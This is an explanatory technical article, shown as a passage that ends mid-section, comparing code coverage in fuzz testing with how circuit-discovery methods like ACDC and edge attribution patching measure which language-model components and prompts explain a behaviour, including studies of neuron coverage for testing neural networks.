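# Code coverage in fuzzing and prompt coverage in circuit discovery

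## What do code coverage and circuit discovery each measure?

In software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs when testers give it a set of inputs. Fuzzing relies heavily on this measure. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. Circuit discovery comes from mechanistic interpretability, the part of machine-learning research that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside a trained neural network. A researcher runs a language model on a set of prompts (pieces of text for the model to continue) and looks for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

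Code coverage measurement and circuit discovery both look inside a system while it runs, and both produce a number that usually falls between 0 and 1. The numbers are shares of quite different things, and explaining what those things are requires some technical detail about each procedure.

### A program as blocks and jumps

Take a five-line program that works out an entry fee:

```
1  fee = 5
2  if age < 18:
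3      fee = 2
4  if member:
5      fee = fee - 1
```

Programmers think of such code as blocks and the jumps between them. A block is a stretch of code that always runs from its first line to its last. Lines 1 and 2 form a block. After it, the program goes to line 3 or skips to line 4, depending on the visitor's age.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that occurred, counting "yes" and "no" separately for each decision. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that some input followed.

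Suppose the only test is a ten-year-old member. All five statements run, so statement coverage is 100 percent. Both decisions come out "yes", so the test covers only two of the four branch outcomes and one of the four paths. Adding a second test, with a thirty-year-old who is not a member, covers all the branch outcomes but only two of the four paths, because neither test uses a child without a membership or an adult with one. Every further independent `if` doubles the number of paths, and a loop can make it unlimited, so path coverage is rarely practical for a whole program.

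Coverage items are the things a coverage measure counts, and the denominator is the total number of them. For statements and branches, the tester can find the denominator from the program before running any input.

### A language model as a graph

A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. Each of these components reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

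The adding matters. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain, it connects even components in layers far apart, since a late component reads a sum that still contains what the early ones wrote. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. (In a program, "edge" means a jump from one block to another. The word has two meanings in this subject and the context has to settle which.)

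Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has become the field's standard test case. It has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. The count depends on how one draws the graph, and theirs gives every head three separate inputs, for the query, key and value. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, which has the same number of layers and heads, mainly because their graph gives each head a single input.

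### Tasks and pairs of prompts

Circuit discovery starts with the choice of a task that the model performs well, since a mechanism that barely works is hard to locate. The researcher then writes prompts in pairs. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a near copy in which the correct answer changes or disappears. Four tasks come up again and again in this literature:

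| Task | Clean prompt | Right continuation | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Same, but "Sally gave a drink to" |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | The key on the cabinet |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | any number from 42 to 99 | Same, but starting in 1701 |
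| Entity binding | The cup is in box D, the ring is in box C. Box D contains the | cup | Same, but asking about box R |

In the corrupted IOI prompt, neither Mary nor John appears twice, so the prompt gives no particular basis for predicting one name over the other. In the corrupted entity-binding prompt, the question is about a box that the text never mentioned.

The prompts in an IOI pair are near copies so that comparing the two runs cancels out the components that behave much the same on both, such as those that detect that the text is English or that a name should come next. This leaves whatever makes the model predict Mary rather than John once a name is due, which is only part of how it completes the sentence. The choice of corruption therefore determines part of what the circuit will contain.

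### Scoring the edges

The basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the value that a component outputs on a particular prompt. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, storing all activations, and then runs it again on one of the prompts with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, in which case the answer gets worse. Putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

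Corrupting a component and restoring it can give conflicting results. If two heads both supply the name and either is enough, corrupting one of them doesn't change the answer, but restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings back the correct answer. To test an edge instead of a whole component, the researcher swaps only what one component receives from another.

Ablation means replacing a component's output to see what depends on it. The replacement can come from a corrupted prompt, but some researchers use zeros or an average over many prompts instead. These values may put the network in a state it never enters in normal use. For example, if a component's activations lie on a circle, their average lies inside the circle, where there are no activations. Values from a corrupted prompt are at least values the component actually produces.

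Patching tens of thousands of edges one at a time is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge by feeding in the corrupted value, then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's, averaged over the prompts. This divergence compares two whole probability distributions and is zero when they match. If removing an edge increases the divergence by less than a preset threshold, ACDC removes it permanently. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and in one case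 Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC tried the edges affected the result.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the experiments with an estimate. Write z for what a component sends along an edge on the clean prompt and z′ for what it sends on the corrupted one. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

score = (z′ − z) × (slope of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input)

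where the loss is a number that rises as the model does the task worse. (In a real model z and z′ are lists of numbers, and the product is a sum over their entries.) If the signal would fall from 3 to 1 and the loss changes by −0.4 for each unit of signal, the score is (1 − 3) × (−0.4) = 0.8: corrupting this edge should raise the loss by about 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model yield such an attribution score for every edge at once.

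EAP can miss an important edge because it measures the slope of the loss at a single point. If the loss is flat at the clean value, the edge scores near zero, even if moving to the corrupted value would raise the loss substantially. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which blends the numerical representations of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the slopes. Five blends were enough in their experiments. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's.

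### From scores to a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge on each prompt. Researchers then usually average these scores over the whole prompt set, rank the edges, and add them from the top until the circuit performs well enough. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80 percent of the full model's performance as the usual target. Hanna and colleagues, who select edges with a greedy search, aimed for at least 85 percent with 1 to 2 percent of the edges. The ranking normally ignores the sign of the score, so the circuit also includes edges that push the model away from the right answer.

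Averaging scores across prompts can rank an edge that matters a lot to a few prompts below one that matters a little to all of them. For example, if one edge scores 0.5 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.1 on every prompt, their averages are 0.05 and 0.1. Rai and colleagues object that the procedure treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation without checking, and that it can return only one circuit. Code coverage, by contrast, counts a line as reached even if only one input in a million reaches it.

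### Testing the circuit

To test a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The metric m is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, so for the IOI prompt above m is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over the test prompts. (For greater-than and subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues use a difference in probabilities, because many continuations are correct.)

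Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the gap between the ablated and full models. Faithfulness can also fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit that leaves out some heads that reduce the logit difference might reach 4.35, for a faithfulness of 1.1, and a circuit with a logit difference below 0.5 has negative faithfulness.

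The result depends on what "only the circuit intact" means. An edge-level test keeps exactly the edges that the method selected. A source-level test is more lenient because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts, including edges that the method did not select.

To compare two circuits, researchers also compute their edge overlap (the Jaccard index), which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, or about 0.43. Two circuits that each contain 5 percent of the edges, chosen at random, would overlap by only about 0.03, so even a moderate overlap indicates substantial shared structure. Overlap describes which edges a method picked, and Hanna and colleagues showed that it is a poor guide to faithfulness.

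### What each number is a share of

Both methods collect data only from inputs that someone ran, but their results differ in what they reveal about the other inputs. A fuzzer compares what its inputs reached with a list that exists independently of those inputs. After the two tests of the fee program, for example, the tester knows that two of the four paths remain and can identify them from the program text.

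Faithfulness also has a denominator, which is the full model's performance on the same prompts. An f of 0.8 means that the circuit recovers 80 percent of the behaviour on those prompts, but it doesn't measure how representative the prompts are. Researchers often set some prompts aside for testing, which guards against a circuit that only fits particular names or years, but those prompts normally come from the same generator as the ones used for discovery. A circuit found and tested on one sentence template could therefore score a perfect 1 even if the template covers almost none of the ways people write such sentences.

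Circuit papers report the share of the model's edges that are in the circuit (68 of 32,000, for example). This looks like a coverage figure, but it measures how small the circuit is, and researchers want it low.

Conmy and colleagues recommend choosing a clearly defined behaviour because it gives a circuit that people can interpret, whereas a vague one would give a mixture. Researchers had by then explained the behaviour of some small models on every input in their training distribution, but Conmy and colleagues judged this intractable for language models. A narrow prompt set is therefore a reasonable place to start. However, a program supplies a list of items that an input can reach or miss, fixed before anyone chooses the inputs, and a prompt set does not. Someone would need to draw up such a list to calculate a coverage figure for prompts.

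## How does a fuzzer compute coverage, and what does the figure establish?

Many modern fuzzers update their record of covered items after every run, because they use that record to decide which inputs to keep. The denominator is harder to determine than it is in the five-line fee program.

### The feedback loop

Fuzzers differ in how much they record about each run. A black-box fuzzer records only whether the program crashed. A grey-box fuzzer also records some of what happened inside the program, usually the jumps it took between blocks. To allow this, a special compiler adds a few instructions to every block, a process called instrumentation. These instructions write to a shared table whenever the block runs.

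Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out the procedure that most modern fuzzers follow. For a grey-box fuzzer, it works like this:

1. Start with a collection of seed inputs, such as a few valid image files if the program is an image viewer.
2. Pick an input from the collection and mutate it, for example by flipping some bits or overwriting a byte.
3. Run the program on the mutated input and record the jumps.
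4. If the run reached something that no earlier run had reached, add the input to the collection. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Go back to step 2, until time runs out or (in some configurations) the program crashes.

Suppose a program only reaches its main code if a file begins with the four bytes `FUZZ`, and it checks them one at a time. A tool that guesses all four bytes at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success on each try (256⁴ combinations). A coverage-guided fuzzer can find them one by one. Each time the next byte is correct, the program reaches a new block, so the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. If each mutation sets a randomly chosen one of the four bytes to a random value, each step succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. The fuzzer then needs about 4,100 runs on average, provided it always mutates the input it kept most recently.

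If the program compared all four bytes in a single operation, there would be no intermediate blocks to reach, and the fuzzer would have to guess them all at once. Some fuzzers get past such checks with a symbolic executor, a tool that works out from the code which input would satisfy the condition.

### AFL's record of jumps

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, is the best-known fuzzer of this kind. It gives every block a random number when it compiles the program. Each time the program jumps from one block to the next, the inserted code combines the two blocks' numbers into an index and adds 1 to that slot of a table. In the original design the table has 65,536 slots of one byte each, and the index is

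index = (previous block's number, halved and rounded down) XOR (current block's number)

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If block A has the number 12 and block B has the number 9, the jump from A to B goes in slot 15 and the jump from B to A goes in slot 8. If AFL didn't halve the number of the block it jumps from, both jumps would go in slot 5 and AFL couldn't distinguish them.

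After the run, AFL sorts each slot's count into one of eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It keeps an input that fills a previously empty slot or puts a slot in a range that no earlier input produced for that slot. So AFL distinguishes two repetitions of a loop from one, but not 41 from 40. Without these ranges, the collection could fill up with inputs that differ only in how often they repeat the same loop.

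Because the table has a fixed size, two jumps can share a slot. For example, a jump from block 4 to block 13 also goes in slot 15. If the jump from A to B has already filled that slot, AFL will discard an input that takes the other jump for the first time, unless the count falls in a new range or the input does something else new. Losing that input does more harm than an error in the fuzzer's count, because the input may have been the only way into a new part of the program.

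One can estimate how often this happens. If n different jumps land at random in m slots, the expected number of occupied slots is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ)

With 65,536 slots, 10,000 jumps occupy about 9,275 of them, so the count misses about 7 percent of the jumps. With 50,000 jumps, it misses about 30 percent. These jump counts are realistic. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) compares fuzzers on 24 programs that have between 6,700 and 526,300 branches each, although no fuzzer reaches every branch. Newer tools such as AFL++ can give each jump its own slot.

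The percentage in a coverage report usually comes from a separate measurement. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFUZZ*, saved every input that had increased coverage during fuzzing, then reran them on a copy of the program that counts the source lines executed. This allows comparison between fuzzers that track coverage in different ways.

Even then, the figure depends on whether one counts lines, functions or regions, which are a measure similar to branches. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a report from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The inputs reached 77 percent of lines (2,335 of 3,046), 72 percent of functions (139 of 192) and 79 percent of regions (2,004 of 2,530).

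### Ten decisions and 1,024 paths

Suppose a program has ten independent `if` statements in a row, each with a one-line body. One input makes every condition true, and another makes every condition false. Together they reach all 20 branch outcomes, so branch coverage is 100 percent. But they follow only two of the program's 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, or about 0.2 percent.

The paths they miss can contain bugs. Suppose the third body empties a list, the seventh refills it, and the program crashes at the end if the list is empty. The first input empties the list and refills it, and the second never empties it, so neither causes a crash. The program would crash on the quarter of all paths that run the third body but not the seventh.

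AFL's record doesn't distinguish these paths either. Each `if` has three possible jumps (into the body, out of the body, and past it), and the two inputs together take all thirty, so AFL sees nothing new in any other path. It would probably still find this bug quickly, since its mutations produce mixed answers and one path in four crashes. But if the bug needed one particular combination of all ten answers, the feedback wouldn't help, because AFL would treat an input with nine of the ten right the same as an input with none right.

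Loops make the problem worse. If the fee program from the previous section ran once for each visitor in a group, each visitor could take any of four routes, and a group of ten could take 4¹⁰, or just over a million. If the group could be any size, the number of paths would be infinite and there would be no denominator. Testers can instead count only acyclic paths, which never return to the same block. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) lists these among the usual coverage items. AFL's eight ranges are another compromise, because they record that a loop ran more often without treating every sequence of turns through it as a separate item.

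### How much of the program could have run?

Some statements and branches in a program may be impossible to reach. For example, a program might reject negative ages when it reads its input and then check for them again later. No negative age gets past the first check, so the code that handles one after the second check can never run. If a fuzzer has reached 6,000 of a program's 10,000 lines, its coverage is 60 percent. If 3,000 of the other lines are unreachable, it has reached 86 percent of the reachable lines.

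No algorithm can decide for every program whether some input reaches a given line, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Tools instead estimate reachability from the code. Shirai and colleagues cite a finding by Liyanage and colleagues that existing methods of this kind either overestimate or underestimate it.

The code a fuzzer can reach also depends on how the tester set up the fuzzing. Fuzzers usually test a library through a driver, a small program that passes each input to some of the library's functions. Code that the driver never calls, directly or indirectly, can't run. Gao and colleagues classified the obstacles that stop coverage from growing and attributed 61.7 percent of them to the driver's design.

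The denominator can also change over time. Shirai and colleagues examined 2,247 coverage reports for mbedtls, a cryptography library, and found that its coverage fell steadily because the library grew while the number of lines the fuzzer executed hardly changed. A fall in the percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fuzzer is executing less code. Across all the projects they studied, median coverage rose with the number of fuzzing sessions (a correlation of 0.96), but the median correlation within individual projects was only 0.006.

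Coverage also saturates. Once an input has reached a branch, reaching it again adds nothing to the figure, even if the later run uses values that nobody has tried. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, note that this can happen quickly. Böhme and colleagues describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of the fuzzing campaign, while branch coverage crept from 90 to 94 percent. Someone who stopped when the curve flattened would have missed most of them. (Statistical methods can estimate how much remains unseen, which the curve alone doesn't show.)

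### Do fuzzers that cover more code find more bugs?

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found that 14 used coverage to judge how well a fuzzer performed. They recommend using the number of bugs found as the primary measure and coverage only as a secondary one. They argue that covering more code ought to help a fuzzer find bugs but isn't guaranteed to. AFLGo, for example, concentrates on particular places in a program where a bug seems likely rather than trying to maximise overall coverage.

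Klees and colleagues also tested counting bugs by coverage. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if the run took a jump that no earlier crash had taken, or missed one that all the earlier crashes had taken. By this rule, their fuzzers found 57,142 unique crashes in the program cxxfilt. They then ran every crashing input on 812 later versions of the program to see which change had fixed each crash. All but about a hundred of the crashes came from nine bugs, because a single bug can lie on thousands of different routes through the code.

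Part of the case against coverage comes from ordinary software testing. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of fixed sizes (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on) from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. To measure how well each suite found faults, they made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small mistake such as a negated condition, and counted how many copies made a test fail. The correlation between coverage and the number of faults found was moderate to high when they ignored suite size, but only low to moderate among suites of the same size. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting how many faults a suite found.

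Larger test suites cover more code and find more faults, so some of the apparent effect of coverage could be an effect of size. Comparing only suites of the same size is a controversial way to control for this. Suites of equal size drawn from the same tests may have quite similar coverage, which leaves little variation to correlate with fault finding. Böhme and colleagues report that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) considered this way of controlling for size a serious threat to the result, and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments.

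Studies of fuzzers have also disagreed. Li and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 real programs for 24 hours, repeating each run 30 times. They compared line coverage with the number of bugs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were below 0.60. On tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, the fuzzer MOPT covered the most code, but QSYM found the most bugs, including 204 that no other fuzzer found.

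Böhme and colleagues tested whether coverage rises along with the number of bugs found, and whether the fuzzer with the most coverage also finds the most bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each fuzzer on each program, and got 341,595 bug reports. Software and two professional engineers reduced these to 235 distinct bugs. Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated, but ranking the ten fuzzers by each measure gave rankings that agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day.

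These findings are compatible. Suppose fuzzer A has reached 1,000 branches and found 2 bugs after an hour, and 10,000 branches and 12 bugs after a day. Fuzzer B has reached 1,100 branches and found 1 bug after an hour, and 10,500 branches and 11 bugs after a day. Across these four results, coverage and bugs are almost perfectly correlated, but at both times B has reached more branches and found fewer bugs than A.

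Bugs are much rarer than branches, so a ranking of fuzzers by bugs may depend heavily on chance. *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which Böhme wrote with a different set of colleagues, tested this by repeatedly splitting a collection of test programs into random halves and checking whether the fuzzers came out in the same order on both. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly. Rankings by bugs agreed only weakly on the 2022 data, and moderately on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs did on the 2022 data, and equally well on Magma. Much of the disagreement in the earlier study may therefore have come from noise in the bug counts. That makes coverage a reasonable way to compare fuzzers, but nobody can tell from 80 percent coverage how many bugs remain in a program.

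Shirai and colleagues looked at fuzzing in everyday use, with records of about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects. To compare coverage before and after a bug appeared, they used the 5,465 bug reports that they could match to a coverage report on exactly the same version of the code:

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
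| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

The changes were small. An increase could be a single line, and the median change was 0 percent in both groups. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Coverage was more likely to rise, but also more likely to fall, in sessions that found bugs, and Shirai and colleagues think the decreases probably followed large changes to the code. New code often contains new bugs, and it also changes the coverage figure whether or not the fuzzer has improved. So the table shows that changes in coverage and bugs tend to occur together, but not that reaching new lines exposed the bugs.

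### Reaching a bug and noticing it

Low coverage is informative whatever the true correlation is. If 40 percent of a program's reachable lines never ran, the fuzzer did not directly test them and could not have triggered any bugs in them. The coverage report identifies those lines, so the tester can try to reach them with new seeds or a better driver. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but they advise against using a coverage percentage as a quality target.

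High coverage is much weaker evidence, because a fuzzer can run a faulty line without finding the fault. The input has to trigger it. A line that divides by `x − 37` fails only when x is 37, but running it with any other value still marks it as covered. The fuzzer also needs a way to detect that the result is wrong, which testers call an oracle. Most fuzzers only check whether the program crashes or hangs.

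Suppose the last line of the entry-fee example mistakenly had `fee + 1` instead of `fee − 1`, so that members pay more than everyone else. The two tests from the previous section would still cover every statement and every branch outcome. The program wouldn't crash, and a fuzzer could run it for a year without reporting anything. To catch the mistake, someone has to add a check that members pay less.

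Gopinath and colleagues describe several kinds of oracle that detect more than crashes. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to detect errors such as reading outside a block of memory, which often do damage without stopping the program. A differential oracle runs two programs that should do the same thing, such as two readers for the same file format, and reports any difference. A metamorphic oracle checks a relation between results, for example that giving a visitor a membership, with everything else unchanged, never raises the fee. A tester can also specify what counts as a correct output, though this takes more work.

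Görz and colleagues measured how much difference the oracle makes. They planted 141,278 small mistakes in seven programs, using the same idea as Inozemtseva and Holmes, and tested four fuzzers on them. The best, AFL++, reached the location of 30.9 percent of the mistakes and detected 28.3 percent of those it reached, or 8.8 percent overall. Some of the rest were undetectable because they didn't change the program's behaviour. But most of the undetected mistakes that Görz and colleagues examined by hand did change it, and few of those could have caused a crash. Adding a sanitizer for memory errors raised the detection rate among reached mistakes to 34.2 percent, so about two thirds of the mistakes in code the fuzzer had covered still went undetected.

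## What in a neural network could play the part of a branch?

A neural network runs as an ordinary program, so a tester can measure its code coverage, but the measurement is almost useless. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. The inputs reached 100 percent of the lines of each network's Python code, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

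Counting weights (the numbers a network learns in training) instead of lines doesn't help, because even a one-word prompt uses essentially every weight in every layer of a dense transformer. The model multiplies its representation of the text by the same series of weight tables whatever the text is about. The exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers, where the model looks up only the rows it needs. Coverage would therefore be close to 100 percent after the first prompt, and later prompts could hardly add to it.

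Branch outcomes make better coverage items. They form a fixed list, but which ones are taken varies from input to input. They need no cut-off, because each run either takes an outcome or doesn't. The outcome determines which code runs next, so code reachable only through an untaken branch can't have affected the result. In a dense network, someone has to define the items using a threshold or a causal test, and each definition loses some of these advantages.

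### Neurons above a threshold

A neuron is a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that networks have no explicit branches. But a neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later neurons, and in their account its influence grows as its output rises. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as reached if its output exceeds a threshold on at least one input. The denominator is the number of neurons. (Their printed formula has "for all" inputs, but their text makes clear that one is enough.)

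With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that reached every line of code activated between 0.3 and 33.1 percent of the neurons. Neuron coverage also partly distinguishes kinds of input. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, an image typically activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

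The share of neurons counted as covered depends heavily on the threshold, and nothing in the model determines which threshold is right. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 text samples through Meta's language model Llama-2. The samples covered 96.6 percent of neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3 percent at 0.5 and 37.1 percent at 0.75.

Another choice is whether to scale the outputs. Where layers have different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer so that its lowest output becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A neuron with an output of 4 then scores 0.8 if its layer's outputs run from 0 to 5, but only 0.4 if they run from 0 to 10. Whether the neuron counts as reached can therefore depend on the outputs of other neurons in its layer.

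Other measures divide each neuron's output range into k sections and count the sections reached, much as AFL sorts loop counts into ranges. The denominator is then k times the number of neurons. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to attention heads. A head outputs a list of numbers, so *LeCov* reduces the list to one statistic, such as its mean or variance, and divides the range of that statistic into sections. It also measures neuron coverage over the whole generated text, counting a neuron as reached if it passes the threshold at any step.

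To check whether these measures respond to variety, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 test prompts from questions in one category, then repeated this with questions from all categories. On the smaller of two Llama-2 models, neuron coverage rose from 90.8 to 99.6 percent, and coverage of the attention means rose from 8.0 to 9.4 percent. Attention coverage has far more room to grow, but a low figure could mean either that the prompts are too narrow or that no prompt can reach most of the sections, just as no input can reach dead code.

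A coverage measure could avoid thresholds by using neurons' outputs directly. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one such measure, NLC, which is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, but variance can. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

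NLC's developers tried to fix this by ignoring inputs that don't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the inputs. For the values 10, −10, 5 and −5, the final score is 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but 62.5 if 5 and −5 do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that order lowered NLC by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage of full coverage. Thresholds are arbitrary, but they ensure that an item stays reached once any input has reached it.

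### Does neuron coverage help to find errors?

Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, alters an input to make similar networks give different outputs for it while also activating neurons that earlier inputs hadn't. It found thousands of errors, but the search for differing outputs may account for most of them. In three trials on digit images, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and made the inputs more varied, but the tool found fewer differences (776 instead of 871 in the first trial). Pei and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because many differences can have the same cause. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the apparent success of high-coverage testing mainly to the search for errors.

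Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They raised neuron coverage by adding a term that rewards more evenly spread activations to two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that the network gets it wrong. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight image-recognition and driving networks and compared coverage with the attacks' success. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

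These results are evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. They are weaker evidence against using it to describe a test set collected another way, because the extra term pulls the attack away from its original goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

Ren and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of these measures on transformer language models. They tested seven measures, including NLC and several based on single neurons, on classification and text-generation tasks. They treated the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, along with some intermediate values, as neurons and averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens in the text.

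Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs. They took 5,000 correctly classified texts and made two altered sets of the same size. One had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" becoming "Htow", and the other had small changes that made it wrong, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". They then added each set to the original texts and measured coverage again. Averaged over the measures, the changes that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless ones. For example, one measure counts neurons whose outputs fall outside the range seen in training. In models of Llama-2's type, it rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with those that caused errors.

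The measures did better at detecting variety. On the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues compared real texts with two less varied sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases, and ranked test sets by their balance of categories as expected in 30 of 33. The first test comes from the study that introduced NLC, and Kim and colleagues dispute its premise that a more diverse set must have higher coverage. The results are good evidence that coverage tracks this kind of diversity, but not that it measures how thoroughly a test set exercises a model.

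Ren and colleagues used coverage as a fuzzer does, to decide which mutated texts to keep and mutate again. Of 10,000 texts generated at random, 1,589 made the model give a wrong answer. Guidance from ordinary neuron coverage raised this to 1,604, and combining it with two measures of unusually high or low outputs raised it to 2,045, 29 percent more than random generation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2020 result, because Harel-Canada and colleagues changed the attack to pursue coverage directly, while here coverage only affected which texts the fuzzer kept.

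### On-off patterns as paths

A ReLU neuron outputs zero if the weighted sum of its inputs is negative and passes the sum on unchanged if it is positive. Each neuron is therefore either off or on, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold. In a simple network made only of ReLU layers, any two inputs that produce the same full pattern of on and off neurons go through the same linear calculation, much as two inputs to a program can follow the same path.

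The number of patterns grows like the number of paths. Ten ReLUs have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, the same as the program with ten `if` statements. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in the middle of its MLP blocks, which would give 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ patterns for each token, a number with 11,098 digits. (Its neurons use a smoother function than ReLU, so they would need a threshold after all. Attention also means that the MLP pattern alone doesn't determine the calculation.)

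Many of these patterns may be impossible. If two neurons take the same number as input, and the first turns on above 3 and the second above 5, the second can never be on while the first is off. If ten neurons each turn on above a different value of that number, at most 11 of their 1,024 patterns can occur. Neurons with many inputs allow more patterns, but then it is hard to work out which ones an actual prompt could produce.

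Testers can use shorter patterns instead. One method in the review by Ren and colleagues picks one neuron from each of k consecutive layers and counts every on-off combination. With twelve layers of 1,000 neurons and k = 3, the denominator is

10 × 1,000³ × 2³ = 80 billion

because there are ten runs of three consecutive layers. Ren and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because of its cost.

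*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCover, which adapts a software criterion about whether a single condition can change a decision. In one version, the tester needs two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and a chosen neuron in the next layer changes sign too. The denominator is the number of connections between adjacent layers, which is 11 million in the twelve-layer example. This comes closer to showing that one neuron affects another, but two natural prompts will rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron out of a thousand.

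### Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

Some language models contain real branches. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several MLP blocks, called experts, replace the usual single block. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. An expert counts as reached if the router sends it at least one token, and coverage is the number of experts reached divided by the total number across all layers.

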